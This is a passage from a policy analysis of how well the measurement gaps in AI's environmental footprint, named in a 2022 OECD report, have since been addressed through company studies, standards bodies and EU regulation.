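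The 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 could power more than 200 median Gemini prompts a day for every person on Earth. People don't use chatbots that much, so most of the electricity must go to other things, such as training, heavier requests and AI that runs inside other products. According to the IEA, replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use.

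Per-prompt figures also go out of date quickly. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. So Google's May 2025 figure is probably far too high for the same task now, and it doesn't cover the agents that people have started using since.

### A lifecycle study from Mistral

In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a lifecycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. It carried out the assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water.

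Mistral also reported mineral depletion of 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent (a standard unit that weights each material by its scarcity). The OECD had pointed to a German method that includes this impact, but listed no indicator for it. Published figures of this kind are very rare for AI models.

Mistral reports 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply, which is about a page of text. These figures are 38 times Google's for emissions and over 170 times Google's for water.

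Mistral's higher figures don't show that its model is that much less efficient than Google's, because a page of text may be longer than the median Gemini reply, and Mistral counted water and emissions further up the supply chain. Mistral published no electricity figure for a reply, so an outsider can't redo the calculation using Google's method. Both developers' studies are careful, but they can't be used to tell which product is cleaner because they don't follow a common standard. The lack of standards was the first gap the OECD identified.

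### Do developers disclose more or less than in 2022?

On the whole, developers disclose less environmental data now than in 2022, despite these two studies. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers of notable AI models had disclosed since 2010. The share that published environmental data directly peaked in 2022, the year of the OECD's paper, and then fell.

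They also checked which models people used in May 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the traffic. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, and the count came before the Google and Mistral studies. But those studies add little data, since each covers one product at one time.

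One likely reason for the decline is commercial competition. In 2022, many leading models came with a research paper that gave the chip type and training time, from which anyone could estimate the energy used. Developers stopped publishing these details as competition grew.

Without company data, analysts have to rely on outside evidence. The IEA uses satellite images to follow the construction of AI data centres, whose capacity more than tripled in 18 months. It says there are no comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI, and asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. The OECD asked for much the same thing in 2022.

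### Water and land

In 2022 only about 33 to 50% of data centre operators compiled and reported their water use. Larger operators in the European Union now have to report it by law, but reporting elsewhere still varies a lot. A town also can't work out from a company-wide total how much water a particular data centre takes from the local river.

National estimates have improved more than company reports have. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and about 800 billion litres indirectly through the power stations that supply them. If these figures are roughly right, a report that covers only on-site water use omits more than nine-tenths of the total. The indirect figure is very uncertain because much of it is evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, and how much of that to attribute to electricity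 generation is debatable.

The United Nations University's *Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, estimates the land footprint of the electricity that AI uses, as well as its carbon and water footprints. It finds that low-carbon electricity isn't always low in water or land use. For instance, a data centre that switches from gas to hydropower may cut its emissions but increase its water footprint.

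This fills part of the fourth gap. The OECD wanted research to go beyond carbon and beyond the operations stage. The footprints in the United Nations University report go beyond carbon, but they cover only electricity, so they leave out mines, chip factories and scrapyards. Mistral's assessment includes some of these impacts for one model.

### Who bears the costs?

The OECD report has weaker evidence for its fifth gap than for the others. It says that experts anticipate disproportionate harm to emerging economies, but it does not estimate that harm. Its main statistic for this gap is that the United States, the European Union and China publish the most research on AI and the environment, which doesn't show who is harmed.

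The OECD's expectation is best supported for mining the hardware's raw materials and disposing of the hardware. Mining for metals such as cobalt and copper damages local land and water, and the OECD also notes serious human rights risks. Developing countries handle much of the world's electronic waste. Computing and communications infrastructure accounts for about 12 million tonnes of the world's electronic waste a year, a quarter of the total, but AI's share is unknown.

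The environmental effects of running data centres occur mostly in countries that have many of them, and the pollution depends on the local power supply. By 2030, Kitson reports, the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres, coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables to meet around 70% of demand in the European Union. A user in Kenya whose request goes to a data centre in Virginia causes emissions, and perhaps local air pollution, in the United States.

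Local residents can also face higher electricity bills or competition for grid capacity. The OECD cites reports that new housing in west London stalled because data centres had taken up the available power. The IEA finds that new data centres can raise prices where supply is tight by forcing expensive investment, or lower them where there is spare capacity by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more customers. Regulators decide who pays for new power lines.

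So rich countries don't export all of AI's environmental damage. The United Nations University describes the pattern more carefully than the OECD did, saying that the benefits often cross borders while the burdens can concentrate in particular communities, in rich or poor countries. The IEA expects the economic growth from AI to be concentrated in high-income countries, so a mining region in a poor country could suffer some of the damage and gain little. Testing that would require following the hardware from the mine to the scrapyard and recording where each impact occurs, and companies don't publish the data needed to do this.

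## Who has taken up the report's agenda, and what has it changed?

Since 2022 the OECD has mostly returned to the Expert Group's original question of how much AI compute each country has. The group's next paper was *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Caira led the drafting again, with a contribution from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The blueprint helps governments plan their AI compute and sorts what they should consider into capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Sustainability is part of resilience, along with security and sovereignty.

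The blueprint gives sustainability about half a page and cites the 2022 report for more detail. Most of that half page is questions for governments, such as how much energy and water their AI compute uses, how much of that is due to AI specifically, and whether the national grid can support more. These are sensible questions, but the OECD had just found that few governments tracked even the electricity use of data centres as a whole. The executive summary lists six findings, on topics such as data collection, skills and supply chains, but none mentions the environment.

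In 2025 the OECD began to collect data for the blueprint's framework. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues counted "cloud regions", the physical hubs where large cloud providers run hardware suited to AI. They grouped economies by the public cloud compute available in each.

This count shows where compute is, but not what it consumes. A cloud region that uses 10 gigawatt-hours a year counts the same as one that uses 1,000. The method also covers only public cloud services, so it misses data centres that a company builds to train its own models.

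The OECD also seems to have dropped "Climate" from the Expert Group's name. Its web page *AI Compute and the Environment* uses the 2022 name and describes a "data-gathering exercise" with major AI computing companies on energy consumption. Another OECD page, *AI Compute*, calls the group the Expert Group on AI Compute and doesn't mention the exercise. Neither page gives any results. Even a few totals from those companies would have helped fill the second of the report's five gaps, the lack of data.

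The OECD AI Principles, which member countries adopted in 2019, changed slightly in May 2024. The original text already listed "protecting natural environments" among the benefits that AI should bring. The revision added "environmental sustainability" to the goals in the first principle, but it contains no call to measure AI's footprint. UNESCO had already gone further in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the OECD report quotes. It asked governments to assess AI's direct and indirect environmental impacts, and not to use AI where the harm would be disproportionate.

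### The IEEE standard

Arti Garg is the best-documented link between the Expert Group and later work on standards. In 2022 Garg worked at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and gave the group "support and guidance". Garg now chairs the working group writing the *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (P7100) for the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards.

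P7100 would set out how to report the energy use of training and inference, and the resulting carbon emissions and water consumption. It would also include methods for separating AI from general-purpose computing, the third gap the OECD identified. The published scope doesn't mention making, transporting or discarding the hardware, so P7100 may do little to close the fourth gap.

The IEEE authorised the project in June 2024 and still lists it as active, with no approved standard. A tentative calendar from February 2026 scheduled publication for that year.

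On 12 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, the OECD and the IEEE held a meeting to gather material for P7100. *The hidden cost of AI*, a blog post that both organisations published, summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. One speaker said that for some models, inference has used more energy than training after 50 million uses. If that is right, a model used 500 million times needs about ten times as much energy for inference as for training.

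Another speaker said many companies use their energy consumption as a proxy for water use, and that such methods can be wrong by up to 500%. The blog post doesn't give a source for this number or explain how to read it. If it means the true figure can be 500% above the estimate, the invented data centre's 180 million litres a year could be 1,080 million. An error of that size is plausible for a single site, because the water needed per kilowatt-hour depends heavily on the cooling system and the climate. But this is only one speaker's claim, and I wouldn't use it to correct anyone's figures.

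The moderator of the water session said that regulatory requirements don't include water. This was already untrue in the European Union, where large data centres had to start reporting water use in September 2024.

### From no standard to several

The OECD's first gap was the lack of common standards. Several organisations are now working on them:

- ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published a technical report in mid-2025, ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025). It describes possible metrics for matters including carbon, pollution, waste and transport, and leaves out AI's environmental benefits.
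- CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18287* is a draft European standard with a single calculation method for AI systems and services, plus guidelines for reporting.
- ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) reached final draft in April 2026. ETSI is a European telecoms standards body, and the ITU has a matching document, L.1801.
- IEEE's *Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement of Artificial Intelligence Model Training* is a second, narrower IEEE project, which began in September 2025.
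- Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI* extends an existing ISO standard for the carbon emissions of software to the whole life of an AI system.

The risk now is that these recognised methods will produce different "carbon footprints" for the same model. A developer who followed the narrower IEEE method would report emissions from training alone. Under SCI for AI, the same developer would also count emissions from running the model, and could get a much larger figure.

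The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) is meant to prevent such conflicts. The French environment ministry leads this work, which brings together experts from ISO, the ITU and the IEEE, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. The OECD recommended a similar effort in 2022, when it called for international standards bodies to develop a common framework and offered to contribute.

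The Coalition goes further than the OECD in some places. It wants assessments to include data collection, cleaning and storage, which the 2022 report mostly left out. The Coalition also says that when AI shares a building with other computing, assessors must assign AI a share of the impact and document their assumptions, even if the split is uncertain.

The Coalition also wants assessors to report direct and indirect effects separately, whereas the OECD's one indicator for indirect impacts gives a net result. Separate reporting seems better, because a net figure would mix a fairly solid estimate of direct effects with a speculative estimate of indirect ones, and readers couldn't see the solid one.

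The Coalition is more cautious on the fourth gap. It would accept first assessments that cover only greenhouse gas emissions, since energy data are easier to get, and add water and materials later. The ITU plans guidelines for adding up AI's impact at city, country and global level. These would fit the OECD's request for national figures, but they aren't due until 2027, according to the Coalition's calendar.

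The OECD's role is now partly to collect measurement methods. In a November 2025 work plan, the G7 countries asked for an overview of voluntary ways to measure the energy and resources that AI models need. The OECD will add new methods to its online catalogue of AI tools as they appear.

### The ITU's two reports

The UN's telecommunications agency published its own list of measurement gaps in ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025). Its follow-up, ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2026), proposes solutions. Most of the OECD's gaps appear again:

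| OECD's gap (2022) | ITU, 2025 | ITU, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No common standards | Tools, units and lifecycle boundaries differ | Common indicators, in line with ISO and ITU methods |
| Too little data | Too many estimates, too few measurements | Sensors and software that measure use as it happens |
| AI hard to separate from other computing | Not listed as a gap | Not listed as a gap |
| Too much focus on operational energy and emissions | Supply chains and water under-reported; too much focus on carbon | Add water, supply chains and electronic waste |
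| Weak transparency and equity across countries | Transparency only | Cheap tools for places with few resources |

The ITU adds another gap, the neglect of inference and of how people use AI, such as how long their prompts are and how often they retry. This may be because staff from HSBC, Lloyds, Mastercard and the sports retailer Decathlon, which buy AI services, helped draft the 2025 report, while the companies in the OECD's Expert Group mostly sold AI compute. Buyers can't change how a developer trained a model, but they can choose a smaller one or use AI less.

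The 2025 report is also more specific about calculation, describing, for example, how to spread training emissions over a model's expected number of uses. Training BERT emitted 754 kilograms of CO2e, which would add 0.75 grams to each use if the developer expected a million uses, and 0.0075 grams if it expected 100 million. A developer could therefore cut its figure per use a hundredfold just by assuming higher demand. The ITU recognises this problem and asks for common rules.

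The OECD suggested looking for proxy measures of AI's share of computing, while the ITU tells developers to report actual consumption and avoid proxies. The ITU is right about companies that can measure their own consumption, but outsiders can only estimate it until those companies publish their figures. Elsewhere in its report, the ITU accepts this and asks for guidance on which proxies to use.

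Its 2026 solutions come from a hackathon and are mostly prototypes. One uses sensors to record energy and water use in small AI installations. Another, the AI Eco-Twin Calculator, gives "real-time feedback" but bases its estimates on the processor's rated power, the data centre's PUE and the average emissions of the regional grid, an approach the 2025 report had criticised. None of the prototypes gives outsiders access to the meters in large commercial data centres, which record the missing data.

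### What EU law requires

The European Union now requires some of this reporting by law. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which the European Commission adopted in March 2024, operators must report on data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. The invented data centre's computers use 100 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 11,400 kilowatts, which is far above the threshold.

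The regulation covers five of the OECD's 23 indicators: electricity consumption, renewable energy consumption, PUE, water withdrawal (which it calls water input) and WUE. It also settles an ambiguity in the OECD's list by basing WUE on the water entering the data centre, so the invented data centre would have to report 2.25 litres per kilowatt-hour rather than 1.8.

Operators must also report how much waste heat they reuse, which the OECD had no indicator for. They don't have to report emissions, electronic waste or the impacts of making the equipment. The EU publishes totals and averages from its database but keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential.

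The EU AI Act covers models instead of buildings. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's energy consumption, or estimate it from the computing resources used if they don't know it. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". The Act doesn't require developers to document a model's water use or emissions.

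The two laws together still don't show how much of a data centre's electricity goes to AI. The operator of the invented data centre would report 115 gigawatt-hours, but not what the computers were doing. A developer using the building would report its model's total energy use without having to separate out the energy used there. Separating AI from other computing would require figures for both total electricity use and AI energy use at the same site.

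*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) finds that existing rules focus on training rather than inference, and that few places outside the EU require AI-specific energy disclosure. It proposes amending the AI Act so that developers must disclose the energy used for inference and where the computing takes place. It also proposes a right for users to opt out of unnecessary generative AI features.

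Some authorities have acted on local evidence without needing to know AI's share of the load. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes two cases. Ireland's utilities regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand from the grid. In Chile, a court partially annulled the approval of a Google data centre in February 2024, ruling that the assessment had to consider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said a new proposal would use air cooling.

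### Influence or parallel work?

The clearest evidence of the OECD's direct influence is its own blueprint, which cites the 2022 report. Garg moved from the Expert Group to chair P7100, which is good evidence that people and ideas carried over, although it doesn't show that the report's text shaped the standard. The Coalition's work has similar overlaps. The 2025 version involved Luccioni, whom the OECD had interviewed, and Miailhe, who had co-chaired Project RAISE, and Garg contributed to the 2026 version.

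Some of the report's vocabulary has also spread. The Coalition defines a "life cycle of AI compute resources" with five stages. It uses the OECD's four but separates raw material extraction from production. The ITU's 2026 report has a figure captioned "AI compute resources life cycle /stages", but neither the caption nor the text mentions the OECD. The phrase is unusual, so it probably comes from the OECD, perhaps through the Coalition. The ITU's 2025 report lists the Coalition's first paper among its 31 sources, but not the OECD's report.

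The ITU and the OECD list similar gaps, but this is weaker evidence of influence. Both drew on some of the same research, including Patterson's work at Google, and anyone trying to measure AI's footprint would soon have noticed that data on water and manufacturing were scarce.

The EU's data centre rules seem to have developed in parallel with the OECD's work, since the Commission proposed mandatory reporting by data centres in July 2021, more than a year before the OECD published its report. The European Parliament added the energy requirement to its draft of the AI Act in June 2023. The OECD's report may have influenced that addition, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.
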